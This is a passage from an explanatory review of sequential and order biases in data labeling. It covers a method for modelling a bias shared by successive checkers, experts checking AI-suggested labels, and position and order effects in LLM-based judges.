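The study contains too little data to show whether one item influenced the next. The researchers checked whether any of six especially blatant cases made the next five items more likely to annoy. They found no effect, but six cases are a very weak test. A full regression wouldn't have helped much, because the second annotator marked only 66 uses as annoying, and by chance only about four of those would come right after another. An annotator who avoided half of these repetitions would have two, which no test could distinguish from luck. Audits of rare labels therefore need far more items than one would expect from the total number labeled.

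### Tracking a bias that checkers share

The usual response to a doubtful label is to ask another person, but this helps less if the next checker has the same bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, present a method that jointly estimates whether the current label is right and whether a bias shared by successive checkers is influencing their answers.

The method gives the chance that a checker supports the current label as

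P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^−(±w + shift))

Here w measures how well checkers can tell right labels from wrong ones, and w has a plus sign if the label is right and a minus sign if wrong. The shift is zero unless the shared bias is active.

Suppose w is 1 and an active bias adds 2 in the label's favor. Before any checks, the label has a 70% chance of being right, and the bias separately has a 30% chance of being active. Five checkers then all support the label.

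| Label | Shared bias | Probability before the checks | Chance that a checker supports the label | Probability after five supporting checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Inactive | 49% | 73% | 36% |
| Right | Active | 21% | 95% | 58% |
| Wrong | Inactive | 21% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Wrong | Active | 9% | 73% | 6.6% |

A team that treated the five checks as independent and ignored the bias would be 99.7% sure the label was right. JABER's calculation gives 93%. More checks of the same kind can't distinguish the first row from the last, because checkers support the label equally often in both. The team needs a different kind of check, such as one from an expert who saw the item in a different order.

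JABER can accept the label, request another inspection, get a new label, send the item to a final arbiter or leave it unresolved. It calculates several steps ahead and chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, which includes the cost of checks and a penalty for mistakes.

In simulations, this joint estimate reduced the total cost by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. Planning several steps ahead rather than one reduced the total cost by 10.05% when mistakes were expensive and by 3.40% when they were cheaper.

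In the more realistic test, which was small, language models rather than people checked the labels on 40 factual claims. Eight claims started with the wrong label, and some of the models received the same potentially misleading background text. JABER and several simpler methods made no mistakes, and the best fixed sequence of checks had the same cost as JABER. With lower penalties for mistakes and unresolved items, JABER's cost was 19.33% higher than that of the version with separate probabilities.

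Another of the paper's tests gives stronger reason to worry about shared bias. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, later AI judgments agreed with the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so their agreement was almost useless for telling whether the first choice was right.

To use the method against order effects, a team would need to know how strongly the previous item shifts each expert's answers. An audit could estimate this, but only with thousands of decisions.

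### When experts check AI suggestions

Many teams now have people check AI-suggested labels. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and describe a broad shift from producing labels to verifying them. They warn that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. An AI suggestion might reduce the influence of the previous item by giving the expert a different starting point, but it can also lead everyone who sees it to the same error.

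Beck and colleagues tested several parts of this process in an experiment. Crowd workers checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted errors.

Early AI suggestions did not influence later judgments. Workers were about equally accurate on the last seven suggestions whether the first three were all right or all wrong. This is mildly reassuring about sequential bias, but it concerns trust in the AI system and doesn't test whether one item influences the next.

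Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more favorable towards AI missed more errors. Workers also rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, if rejecting one required the extra effort of entering the correct figure, so their overall accuracy changed little.

Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. An expert in emissions accounting should do much better on the second kind, but the experiment had no expert group to test this. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

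Experts who check AI labels could record their own answer before they see the suggestion. This takes longer, but it keeps at least one independent judgment of each item.

### AI judges have order effects too

Replacing experts with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove order effects. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three small, inexpensive models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals, all in one prompt, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models showed similar patterns.

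Part of this 6.4-point gap probably comes from the false alternation that short sequences produce. Because each batch contained the same 30 proposals, even a perfectly consistent judge would show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The confidence interval for the measured gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points, so some alternation remains, but it may be only half as large as measured.

Sorting items can make an AI judge's behavior hard to interpret. *AMEL* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 21 questions in a single conversation. When the items ran from clearly positive to clearly negative, its rate of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. The paper calls this drift, but an unbiased judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. Mixing the items removed the upward trend, though the model then leaned towards "no" throughout.

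Unlike a human expert, an AI judge can assess each item in a fresh prompt, with no memory of the last one. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that when a model grades several items together, its earlier verdicts and the text of the other items affect its answers. A majority vote over nine different orders still left 52% to 60% of the changed verdicts in place. They recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt, and note that reusing the stored part of the prompt avoids most of the extra cost. The prompt must also leave out old scores, which can remain attached to a revised answer or carry over from an earlier stage (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026).

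Even when an AI judge sees each comparison in a fresh prompt, the order of the two answers can affect its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four AI judges and 53% for the least. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI judges by how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a tiny gap can still give inconsistent verdicts, because favoring the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can bring the win rate back to 50%.

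A team can ask an AI judge about each pair in both orders and treat the pair as undecided if the verdict changes. Sending only the undecided pairs to an expert would save her a lot of time. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that AI judges' position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, so most of the pairs she receives would be close. Order is most likely to affect her judgment on those pairs too, so they are the best ones to pay a second expert to review in a different random order.
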